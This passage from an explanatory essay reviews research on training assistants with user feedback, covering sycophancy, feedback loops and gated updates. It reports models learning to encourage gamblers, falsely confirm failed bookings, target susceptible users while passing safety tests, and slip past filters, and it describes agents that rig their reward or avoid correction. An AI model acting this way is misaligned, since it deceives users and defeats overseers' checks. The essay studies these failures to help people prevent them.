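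Freezing the Love model would not have helped, because the researchers had already trained it before they used it to train the policy, and the user reactions it learned from already favored goodbyes. Updating the model might eventually have helped if users had stopped giving hearts to unwanted goodbyes.

### Targeting the users who can be manipulated

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, looked for outcomes more harmful than cheerful goodbyes. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on feedback from users simulated by another language model. In each round, the simulated users talked with the model and rated each conversation from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of conversations counted as a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as a thumbs-down. They trained the model on these labels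 and repeated the process until ratings stopped rising.

They used four settings:

- **Therapy.** Users described a destructive habit and wanted encouragement to continue. The policy learned to give it, and told one pharmacist with a gambling addiction that her plan to sell medication from work was clever.
- **Booking.** The policy's booking tool always failed, but users couldn't see this. The policy learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to talk users out of the trip.
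- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. The policy learned to leave out the drawbacks.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their views in their questions, and the policy learned to agree strongly with even the most extreme ones.

The starting model had already been through safety training and almost always behaved well, except in some of its answers in the advice setting. Harmful behaviour still appeared within a few rounds of training. Similar training had similar effects on three sizes of another model, Gemma 2, including one with 27 billion parameters.

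In the therapy setting, the researchers then had most users reward good advice and only a few reward encouragement. Even when those few were just 2% of users, the policy learned to recognise them from their background information and encourage their habits, while giving everyone else sound advice.

Average ratings would barely change if a model learned to give encouragement instead of sound advice only to susceptible users. Suppose these users are 2% of the total and rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A policy that always gives sound advice averages 0.96, and one that encourages the susceptible users and gives everyone else sound advice averages 1. Training favours the second policy, but average approval would rise by only 0.04.

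At first the susceptible users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, which made them easy to pick out. But the policy also learned to target them when their profiles differed only in saying that they liked red instead of blue, and it learned this faster. In another test all users' first messages were identical, so the policy had to work out during the conversation which users were susceptible. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of those with other users.

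### Safeguards that backfired

Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety data to every round of training. In the therapy setting, this barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the policy's results on standard safety tests, so a developer might have concluded that it had worked.

The researchers also had GPT-4o-mini reject harmful conversations before the policy trained on them. This often helped, though none of the four versions they tried was clearly the best. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the policy from lying about failed bookings, but the policy learned to discourage users from booking instead. Customers would soon discover that a ticket didn't exist, but they might never suspect a gentle warning about the weather in New York.

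Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change in the harmful policies. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the tests showed no difference from the starting model. The tests didn't include the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, so they measured how the policies treated users who weren't susceptible.

The model that simulated the users stayed fixed throughout, yet the policy became more harmful by learning what those users rewarded. Freezing the scorer would therefore not have prevented the harm.

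### How realistic were the users?

The experiments by Williams and colleagues show what training does if some users reward harmful answers. They can't show how many real people would do so, because the researchers simulated the users and told the rating model how a susceptible one would react. The researchers acknowledge that some details are unrealistic. For example, the booking tool always fails, and in the advice setting, users who chose the harmful option always had a good experience and tended to give higher ratings afterwards.

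The team's defence is that a small minority of users is enough to produce sycophancy. Some people prefer validation, some rate an answer before its consequences appear, and some can't see what the assistant has done. A few may deliberately reward bad behaviour. It seems plausible that at least 2% of users in some settings fit one of these descriptions, and GPT-4o did encourage real people to act impulsively after its update. The team didn't run the experiment on real users because it would have been very expensive and might have been unethical.

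Real feedback is also much sparser than in the simulations, where every conversation received a rating. If 2% of messages come from susceptible users and one message in a thousand gets a reaction, only 2 in every 100,000 messages produce the feedback that trains the policy to target those users. But an assistant that answers 100 million messages a day would still collect about 2,000 such reactions. Small services are probably safer from this kind of targeting because they have less data.

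Developers can also combine approval with other rewards, as OpenAI and Meta did, whereas Williams and colleagues mostly trained on approval alone. Their safety data and filters only approximate the safeguards a company would use. The experiments are good evidence that a model can learn through training to identify susceptible users, but weak evidence of how often this would happen in a product.

### Annotators favour agreement too

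People who defend learning from users point out that annotators also reward agreement. Shapira and colleagues tested reward models trained on human comparisons collected for that purpose, without feedback from users of a deployed product. The models still favoured answers that agreed with the user's mistake on about a third of prompts. Replacing users with annotators reduces sycophancy only if annotators are less biased towards agreement than users are.

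Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) compared three public collections of human judgements in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's crowdworkers acted as users. In Chatbot Arena, real users voted on answers to their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries compared answers in a project designed to capture different values. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim. The table gives the share of comparisons in which people preferred the more agreeable answer, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

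| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

The overall preference for agreement is small, and much of it occurs where the user is right. This weakens the simple claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. However, a reward model trained on many valid claims could still learn to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false claims.

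The bottom row is the most relevant to the choice between users and annotators. When people made moral claims that didn't hold up, Chatbot Arena's users clearly preferred answers that supported them, while the annotators in Community Alignment slightly preferred answers that didn't. This fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they judge answers to their own prompts. But the collections also differ in their questions, instructions and answers, and Chatbot Arena usually compares answers from two different models, so this isn't a clean test. Across all claims, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than Chatbot Arena's users did. Who the annotators are and what the developer asks them seem to matter as much as whether they are users.

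Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 appealing values that seemed likely to encourage sycophancy and had Claude Opus write scoring instructions for them. The instructions for "social harmony" were to reward answers that avoid contentious corrections, even when the user is factually wrong. After 1,000 training steps, small models agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when their judges emphasised these values, 37.9% with a neutral judge, and 36.9% when their judges emphasised the opposite. The effect is modest, and 20 values picked at random had effects in both directions.

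A system can also become more sycophantic without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models by putting a one-paragraph description of the user before a question. Inappropriate agreement rose in all of them, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A developer who freezes both the reward model and the policy could still make an assistant more sycophantic by giving it a memory of its users.

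### Approval as a measurement

User approval contains useful information. OpenAI says that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and user complaints helped it recognise the faulty GPT-4o update within two days. Han and colleagues found that hearts were generally positively correlated with helpfulness in their experiments but were negatively correlated with safety.

They also tested whether their Love model could predict how users would react to a new policy. Across ten versions they hadn't trained directly on Love reactions, the correlation between the model's average score and the change in the rate of those reactions was 0.95. They recommend using such scores, alongside checks of helpfulness, accuracy and safety, to decide whether to release a new version. Approval is presumably a more reliable measure when training hasn't rewarded it. OpenAI both trained on ratings and used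 them in its A/B test, which made a good result harder to interpret.

Another team at Meta gave user reactions a smaller role. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team tried to predict five kinds of user reaction but found the data noisy even after heavy filtering. They used only two of the predictions, whether a user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up, and only to select examples for the policy to imitate. Annotators' preferences remained the main reward. This lets a developer learn from users without training the policy directly to please them, though the selected examples can still pass on some of the users' bias.

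### Slower signals

If quick reactions favour flattery, a developer could check later whether people come back or keep what the assistant made for them. Han and colleagues found that users who gave more hearts on their first day were somewhat more likely to be active in their second week, while those who gave more thumbs-down ratings were less likely. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and use it for longer.

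Slower signals can reveal mistakes that a reward model misses. Nie and colleagues tested each new version on users for a week. Before they released version 12, a reward model built from users' conversations had scored its responses higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons, which was unusually high. But in the week-long test, active users' engagement with the characters fell by 2.9%. The policy had overoptimised the reward model and begun to use far more emojis. The team now treats a result above 65% in these comparisons as a warning.

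Some developers optimise a slower signal directly. *SAGE* (2026) describes a deployed chatbot whose standing instructions change in cycles of about 48 hours. In each cycle, the developers test one to three new sets of instructions that have passed a clinical review against the current set, comparing how many users return the next day. Only the instructions change, so the developers can read and reverse each change. *SAGE* includes no comparison with thumbs ratings, so it does not show that optimising for next-day returns leads to better advice.

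Slower signals are harder to learn from. Han and colleagues warn that long-term outcomes such as retention can be much harder to predict from individual responses. A user who returns tomorrow may have read forty messages today, and it's unclear which of them helped. Chance also matters more when each user supplies only one result. With 10,000 users in each group and about 40% returning, chance can easily produce a difference of one percentage point.

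A longer wait also doesn't remove the incentive to flatter. The gambler in the therapy setting might return to an encouraging chatbot every day for months, and Meta's week-long tests measured how much people used its characters, not whether the conversations were good for them. Waiting helps most when flattery can't produce the delayed result. A user might give a false booking confirmation a thumbs-up at once, but they won't be able to board the plane. Cursor's measure of how much of an assistant's code programmers keep has some of the same advantage, because bad code tends to cause trouble later. Therapy and companionship have few results of this kind, and they are also where approval seems most likely to mislead. In Meta's trial, Love reactions increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

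## What happens when the system changes the people who teach it?

A one-off bias in feedback has a fixed size. If users slightly favour agreement, training amplifies that preference, but a developer can measure the result and correct for it. Correction is harder when the assistant influences the people whose feedback trains it. An assistant that talks to someone every day can change what that person believes and expects, so the bias in each round of feedback depends on what the assistant did in earlier rounds. Preferences also drift for reasons unrelated to the assistant, but that drift has no particular tendency to favour what the assistant already does.

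### Four rounds of agreement

In the earlier example, a policy agreed with a user's false belief 30% of the time before training. After round $t$ of training, its rate of agreement $p_t$ satisfies

$$\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + s\,g_t$$

$p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference policy's rate of agreement, $s$ is again the strength of optimisation, and $g_t$ is agreement's lead in score. With the earlier values, 1 and 0.5, each round adds 0.5 to the reference policy's log-odds. The table shows four rounds with different reference policies, and with users who either stay the same or grow used to agreement and reward it more each round.

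| Reference policy | Added to the log-odds | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last round's | 0.5 every round | 41% | 54% | 66% | 76% |
| Last round's | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 41% | 56% | 72% | 85% |
| Original | 0.5 every round | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Original | 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 41% | 44% | 46% | 49% |

In the top row, agreement rises to 76% even though users haven't changed. Each round starts from the previous round's policy, so the developer has in effect trained four times as hard on the same bias. If users also grow used to agreement, it reaches 85%. Keeping the original reference policy prevents this build-up, as it would have for CodeBot's refusals, but it doesn't stop users from changing, and if they do, agreement still rises to 49%.

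The original reference also makes it easier to recover. If users tire of flattery and the gap becomes −0.5, the next round takes a policy with the original reference down to 21%, while a policy that has climbed to 76% by small steps falls only to 66%. But the same penalty also holds back good changes that need many rounds to build up.

### What agreement does to people

The growing increments in that example are an assumption about people, and researchers have begun to test parts of it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first compared 11 chat models with human advisers. The models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than the advisers did. When an online community had judged someone to be in the wrong, the models took that person's side in 51% of cases.

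The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Those who received endorsement rated themselves 62%, 43% and 25% more in the right, with the smallest effect in the live conversations. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, half of those who had received endorsement apologised or admitted fault, compared with three quarters of the rest.

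Participants nevertheless rated the endorsing replies 9–15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and were 13% more willing to return to it. A reward model trained on those ratings would learn to favour the replies that had made people less willing to apologise. Participants trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written rather than human-written, but the reply changed their judgement just as much.

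These experiments compare endorsement with disapproval, so they can't show how much of the difference came from flattery and how much from criticism that made people reconsider. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as endorsement. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral chatbot. In a test with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person, and no worse at taking that person's perspective, than a conversation with the neutral one. Cheng and colleagues measured slightly different outcomes, but the result suggests that criticism explains part of the effect they found.

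### Three weeks of advice

A feedback loop also needs changes in people that outlast a conversation. In their main experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot discussed personal dilemmas with it 12 times over three weeks. Participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from the chatbot and from friends and family on a seven-point scale, and the gap between the two ratings was 0.37 points smaller in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. The sycophantic group was also slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions (5.51 versus 5.70). Its members didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility didn't change.

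The chatbots' instructions stayed the same throughout, and they remembered nothing between conversations, so any trend in the ratings came from the participants. People felt increasingly understood as the weeks passed, and the rise was steeper with the sycophantic version. No other rating taken after each session went up. For example, participants rated the sycophantic version more helpful, but that rating didn't rise over time. The study therefore supports growing increments only if the reward depends on something like feeling understood. A reward based on helpfulness ratings would look more like the constant 0.5.

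Another 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Most (54.6%) picked the sycophantic version, mainly because they felt it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say their choice gave the most useful advice. Letting users pick a chatbot's personality is therefore unlikely to keep flattery out of the feedback.

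Longitudinal results need a comparison group. In the three-week study *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), people with a sycophantic AI increasingly used it as an "oracle", for example to interpret their relationships. This trend was statistically significant, while the trend for people with a balanced AI was not. But a direct test found no difference between the trends in the study's three groups (p = 0.99), so the increase may simply reflect people getting used to having an AI to ask.

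### Counting the same evidence twice

A chatbot that agrees with people can also change their beliefs about matters of fact. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule with help from a chatbot. A popular chatbot's default replies made them more confident but brought them no closer to the right answer, much as if they had seen only evidence that fitted their guess.

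Careful reasoning reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates users who update their beliefs perfectly by the rules of probability. Users who don't know that the chatbot flatters them can become certain of something false. This still happens, though far less often, to users who know the chatbot might be flattering them and estimate how much as they go.

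Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, modelled the same mistake across a whole population. One AI system serves $N-1$ people who are all trying to estimate some quantity from their own noisy observations. The AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back. Each person treats this report as independent evidence, although it already contains that person's own view, so everyone counts the same evidence again in every round. The population ends up confident in a false value if

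$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

where $\lambda_1$ is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and $\lambda_2$ the weight each person gives to the AI's. Otherwise beliefs converge on the truth.

With 100 users, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to cross the lock-in threshold. How easily this happens depends on how the AI combines beliefs. If it averages its users' beliefs, each user gets a weight of 1/100, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues also note that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large user base doesn't guarantee lock-in.

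In one simulation, 100 language-model agents debated topics such as population decline. The agents consulted an "authority" that they took to be an expert but that only summarised their own opinions. On all four topics, opinions converged near one extreme. Language models told to trust an authority may be easier to sway than people are.

Their real-world evidence comes from WildChat, the collection of ChatGPT conversations that Jin and colleagues used. If models learn from users and users from models, the range of ideas in users' messages should narrow faster after each new version. On the main measure, which covered moral, political and religious concepts, the trend turned downward at all three version changes in the data. When the researchers followed heavy users individually, all six measures showed effects in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. Over the whole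 period, diversity on the main measure fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users.

Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version also answers differently, which could change what people write even if the developer had trained it on no user data.

### When repeated retraining settles

Researchers have studied whether a loop like this ever settles for predictive models in general. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the new data, its predictions change again, and so do the borrowers' outcomes. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable once this retraining no longer changes it.

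Their worked example is a biased coin, but it translates easily to two groups of users. Suppose that 70% of one group and 30% of the other prefer agreeable answers. The assistant treats each group according to the reward model's prediction, which pushes their preferences apart. For every 10 points the prediction is above or below 50%, the share of the group that prefers agreeable answers shifts 2 points from its original value in the same direction. If the reward model starts by predicting 50% for both groups, it will predict 70%, 74% and 74.8% for the first group after successive refits. The predictions eventually settle at 75% for the first group and 25% for the second.

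At that point the reward model is exactly right about its users, partly because it has changed them. Yet another model could have a lower error. A model that predicted 83% and 17% would push the groups to about 77% and 23%. Its predictions would be too extreme, but its average squared error would be 0.183 instead of 0.188, because people with more lopsided preferences are easier to predict. A developer who searched for the reward model with the lowest error after deployment would therefore favour one that made its users more predictable.

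*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, gives the condition under which repeated retraining is certain to settle:

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far the data shift when the model's parameters change, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the training loss curves upward around its minimum, and $\beta$ measures how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The guarantee therefore holds only if people don't react too strongly to small changes in the model. It also requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum, which neural networks used as reward models don't have.

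Perdomo and colleagues also assume that a given model produces the same data whenever the developer deploys it. This assumption fails when users get used to flattery, because if the developer restored last year's model, they would respond to it differently than they did last year.

Settling also doesn't show that the result is good. In the agreement example, suppose the reference policy stays the same and the amount added to the log-odds starts at 0.5 and grows as agreement becomes more common. If the amount grows by 0.1 for every 10-point rise in agreement, the policy settles at about 45%. If it grows by 0.5, the policy settles at about 95%. Both outcomes are stable, so a developer who checked only whether retraining had stopped changing the model would accept either.

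Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it reuses datasets from earlier rounds. Old comparisons have another advantage for a reward model, because people made them before the latest versions of the system could influence their judgment.

### The child who picks a parent

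Everything described so far can happen even if the system doesn't plan to influence anyone. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) examines what happens when an agent learns its reward while pursuing it and understands that its actions affect what it will learn.

In one example, a child will take up whatever career a parent recommends. The mother would recommend banking, which brings a reward of 10, and the father would recommend medicine, which brings a reward of 1. A child who wants the highest reward asks the mother, even if asking her reduces the reward by 1, because 9 is still more than 1. The child determines the reward by choosing which parent to ask, and learns nothing about which career is right.

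Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. In an unriggable process, the agent's expected reward function, $\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]$, is the same whatever policy $\pi$ it follows. They also define a stricter standard: a process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can learn but can't change. For example, if both parents are certain to give the same answer, it makes no difference whom the child asks.

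A riggable process can also make an agent avoid learning. Suppose both parents would say "doctor" if asked, and a child who asks neither values the two careers equally. In a simulation of this case, the agent learned to pursue the banker's money without asking either parent. It calculated its reward as 4.9, but the reward was −0.1 by the parents' standard. Similarly, an assistant that controls when its rating buttons appear could show them after cheerful conversations and hide them after difficult ones.

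The paper concludes that a learning process people can modify while it runs will "almost certainly be riggable". This applies to nearly every form of continual updating, but an agent learns to rig the process only if it is rewarded for doing so. In ordinary RLHF, the current reward model scores each response, and the policy gets no reward for making next month's reward model give higher scores. The incentive to rig grows as developers reward policies for results over longer periods, as Cursor plans to do with Composer.

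### Tampering with feedback

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) look for designs that remove the incentive to tamper, however capable the agent becomes. They define feedback tampering as an agent's inappropriate influence on the feedback that trains its reward. In their small grid-world example, the user wants diamonds, but the agent's initial reward mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the reward if the agent walks past, but the agent can also change the reward settings itself. An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives will make the rewards for both rocks and diamonds positive and collect everything.

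One remedy is to have the agent judge every plan by its current reward, so that it gains nothing from a more generous one later. But if the agent takes into account that a correction would change its future behaviour, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. If it plans as though its reward will never change, it has no reason to avoid the user, so it accepts the correction and goes on to collect diamonds.

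A frozen reward model that the agent can't reach also removes the incentive to tamper while it stays frozen. But developers usually intend to replace it at the next release. A capable agent that knew this, and cared about its present goal beyond that date, would have the same incentive as the agent that avoids the user.

Another remedy is to make learning uninfluenceable. Assistance games, described earlier, are one way to do this. Another is to have the agent pursue the reward that people would have given it if it had never acted on them. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to instructions in an envelope. If an agent is told to follow whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. It gains nothing by doing so if it is told to follow what the envelope would have contained had nobody switched it on. Everitt and colleagues warn that such an agent might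 ignore a genuine correction because people wouldn't have made it in that imagined world.

### Which version of a person counts?

These remedies assume that there is a right answer to protect from interference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider what a system should do if the person's own preferences change and the system helped to change them. Write $\theta_t$ for the person's state of mind at time $t$, $x_t$ for what happens then, and $R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$ for how the person rates it. Continual updating comes close to maximising the sum on the left, and a reward model fitted once and then frozen comes close to the sum on the right:

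$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(x_t) \qquad\qquad \sum_t R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$$

The strongest argument for freezing comes from one of their examples, in which a recommender system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He hates them at first, so the first one scores −100. But seeing it turns him into a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. Under the left-hand sum, converting Bob gives a positive total from the third step, even though he would have objected at the start. The right-hand sum scores every conspiracy theory by his original dislike, so the system doesn't show him any.

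But if Bob is already a believer when the developer fits the reward model, the frozen version will keep showing him conspiracy theories and will even try to revive his interest if he loses it. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining might not end it, because if Bob still believes, he will state the same preference again.

A fixed reward can also drive people away from the preferences it was built on. In a hypothetical case, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would be miserable as one. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write and keep encouraging him after he has come to hate it.

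Changing how far ahead the system plans doesn't fully solve the problem. A system that looks only one step ahead can't carry out a slow campaign to change someone's mind, but it may choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust. Standard RLHF has a similar problem within a single answer, because people rate a response after reading it, and a persuasive response can earn a high rating even if it is wrong. If the reward model has already learned which answers people found persuasive, freezing it preserves this fault.

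Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find serious flaws in all of them. Some permit harmful influence, and others are so cautious that doing nothing is often the only acceptable policy. The most cautious of their own proposals allows a policy only if every version of the person, before and after any change, would prefer it to having no system. Bob before and after his change agrees with himself on nothing, so the system would have to leave him alone. The researchers doubt that a single correct objective exists, but they note that people manage without one when they help friends whose preferences change.

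### Regret and comparison groups

A frozen scorer removes an agent's incentive to influence future scoring, which is an advantage, especially when the agent plans far ahead. But the deployed system still changes its users. The participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study became more attached to a chatbot that learned nothing from them. A frozen scorer also doesn't adjust when users come to regret the advice they took. Someone who follows an assistant's flattering advice, loses a friend and later sees why can complain, but the same advice will get the same high score for the next person until the developer replaces the scorer.

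Updating lets that complaint influence the reward model, though perhaps not by much. Suppose that 10 in 100 users come to regret being flattered and say so, while the other 90 have grown fonder of it. Averaging their feedback moves the reward further towards flattery. People who have stopped using the product send no feedback. To learn from regret, a developer would have to seek it out, for example by asking people months later about advice they had acted on, and give those answers more weight than everyday ratings.

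A developer could also measure how much the system has changed its users. Qiu and colleagues think AI companies are well placed to run randomised experiments on this. One design would give a randomly chosen comparison group an older, less agreeable version, and have both this group and ordinary users judge the same pairs of answers at the start and six months later. Suppose the share preferring the agreeable answer rises from 55% to 65% among ordinary users and from 55% to 58% in the comparison group. About 3 points of the 10-point rise would then be ordinary drift, and the other 7 would come from the newer version. The comparison group's judgements would also roughly substitute for the feedback that people would have given without the newer version's influence, but only roughly, because most of the group have probably used other assistants.

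The experiment wouldn't show whether those 7 points were a change for the worse. A good tutor also changes what students value, and a developer who discarded all such changes would lose some of the product's best effects. Asking people a different question may help a little. In *LLMs as Oracles*, users preferred a model's original answers to those of a retrained version when asked for their immediate preference. When asked to consider self-discovery as well, they chose the retrained version more often, though not by a clear majority.

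## Can a reward model that keeps changing be checked?

A developer can't remove all the bias from user feedback, but it can control what happens between collecting the feedback and releasing a change based on it. Under gated updating, the reward model keeps learning, but each new version must pass set tests before it reaches users, and the developer can always go back to an earlier one. How well this works depends on what the tests can detect and how long they take.

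### A gate for medical software

Medical software has some of the most detailed gates. Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe one that they tried on a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each round has five steps:

1. The gate adds a new batch of patients to the training data and retrains the model.
2. It tests the new model on the same 4,067 patients every time. These patients are never used for training.
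3. It compares the results with set minimums and with the results of the very first model.
4. It approves the new model, approves it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it.
5. Separately, it checks whether the model already in use can cope with the latest patients, and raises an alarm if not.

The first model flagged 72.3% of sepsis cases. In a later round, the researchers contaminated the training data with patients from another hospital, and the new model flagged 70.2%. This was above the minimum of 66% but more than 1.5 points below the first model, so the gate sent it for review. In another round, they corrupted the data so badly that the new model flagged only 42.8% of cases, and the model in use failed on the same data. The gate rejected the new model and raised an alarm about the one in use. A developer in that position has no safe model to release, and rolling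 back may not help, because older versions could also fail on the new patients.

The gate also approved a model that wrongly flagged 14.4% of patients without sepsis, up from 6.7% for the first model, under a very lenient limit on such false alarms. The researchers call their thresholds illustrative, and they engineered most of the difficult rounds, so the experiment shows that the gate follows its rules but not that the rules are good.

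AEGIS did better on a natural test, telling one hospital's patients from another's. With batches of at least 500 patients, it detected every change of hospital and raised no false alarms. But it compares only the patients' measurements, so it would not detect a change in what those measurements mean. A gate for a reward model has a similar limit. Software can detect that users' prompts or the policy's responses have changed, but detecting preference drift requires asking people again what they prefer.

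### Building a gate for a reward model

A gate has to test the policy as well as the reward model, since a reward model's accuracy can hold steady while policies learn to exploit it. It also matters which earlier version the gate uses for comparison. In the CodeBot example, refusals of malware requests start at 99% and lose 0.1 in log-odds every week. A gate that blocks any version that refuses at least two percentage points less often than the one before would not block anything until week 37, when refusals have fallen to 71%. If it compared each version with the original instead, it would block the week 12 version, which refuses just under 97% of the time.

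A fixed test set may also fail a good update when people's preferences have really changed. Chan suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that certain changes to the input make no difference to the output. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws change between 2025 and 2030. For a reward model, a tester could score two answers to a factual question, add the user's own guess to the prompt, and score the answers again. The gap between the scores should stay about the same. This tests for sycophancy without a fixed list of right answers. However, nobody has yet applied the method to systems that keep learning, and Chan doubts that it would be enough alone.

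Safety scores work better as a separate requirement than as part of an average. Suppose an update raises helpfulness by 0.5 and lowers safety by 0.3. An average that weights helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3 would rise by 0.26, so a gate based only on this average would approve the update. Adding a minimum safety score to the gate could block it.

**A limit on distance from the reference policy** restrains large changes, including ones nobody thought to test for. But average distance is a poor guide to harm. Suppose an update reduces the share of CodeBot's answers that include a greeting from 90% to 10%. Counting only the choice of whether to greet, the KL divergence from the old policy is about 1.76. Suppose another update raises the probability of a harmful answer from 1% to 90%, but only on 2% of prompts. The average divergence across all prompts is about 0.08, so a limit of 1 would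 allow this update while blocking the harmless one.

**A fixed part beside an adaptive one** limits what feedback can change. One version of the score is

$$r(x,y) = r_{\mathrm{core}}(x,y) + \mathrm{clip}\left(r_{\mathrm{user}}(x,y),\, -c,\, c\right)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{core}}$ is a reward model that changes only at major releases, $r_{\mathrm{user}}$ keeps learning from users, and clipping keeps the contribution of $r_{\mathrm{user}}$ between $-c$ and $c$. With $c$ at 0.3, users can reverse the core model's ranking of two answers only if the answers' core scores are less than 0.6 apart. This arrangement can't correct errors in the core, and a flattering answer that the core rates only slightly lower can still get the higher combined reward. Chan makes a similar suggestion about AI systems in general, borrowing the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a web of beliefs, in which logic and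 basic values are at the centre and rarely change while the outer beliefs respond to experience.

**Staged rollout** gives a new version to perhaps 1% of users, then 10%, then everyone. It catches faults that appear only in real use, but small faults take a lot of data to detect. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in dissatisfied replies from 2% to 2.2% requires roughly 80,000 messages in each group. A popular product collects that many within hours, while a small one might need months.

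Version records and rollback let the developer undo a mistake. The records need to cover the reward model, the policy, the weights in the reward mixture, any standing instructions and the feedback behind each update. If a developer ships every five hours and finds a fault after two days, nine or ten later versions may have trained on users' reactions to the faulty one. Restoring the old weights doesn't remove those reactions from the data or undo any change in the users.

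### Harm that takes longer than an update

A gate can only block harm that appears before release. The times in this table are rough guesses.

| Problem | When it appears | Check most likely to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Failed edits, broken commands | Minutes to hours | Fixed tests, staged rollout |
| False claims that a task is done | Hours to days | Checking the result |
| Gradual loss of refusals | Weeks to months | Comparison with the original version |
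| Growing dependence on the assistant | Weeks to months | Users kept on an older version |

Cursor's five-hour cycle is long enough to test for failed edits, but too short to find out whether programmers are losing the ability to work without the assistant. Ibrahim and colleagues' study of chatbot advice took three weeks, during which a developer on that schedule would have shipped about 100 versions. Keeping some users on an older version would show the combined effect of all 100, but not which of them caused it. The developer could narrow this down by freezing several small groups of users at different dates, but those users would miss improvements and would still need urgent security fixes.

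Frequent updates also give rare mistakes more chances to get through. Suppose that one update in 100 is harmful and that the tests catch 95% of harmful updates. A developer who ships five versions a year would release a harmful one about every 400 years. One who ships every five hours makes about 1,750 updates a year and would release a harmful one roughly once a year. This comparison overstates the difference, because a version that bundles ten weeks of changes is more likely to contain a harmful one. But a test that is good enough for occasional releases may be too weak for a five-hour cycle.

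### Testing where the system could go

Chan argues that many safety methods assume a model that stays the same, including the test results that developers publish with a new model, testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and RLHF. Cursor's cycle shows that reinforcement learning after pretraining is no longer too expensive to repeat for every product, as Chan says it is, but the training is easier to repeat than the safety work. Chan is more hopeful about classifiers that check a system's inputs and outputs as it runs. Some of these read the model's internal activity and do about as well as a separate language model at a fraction of the cost.

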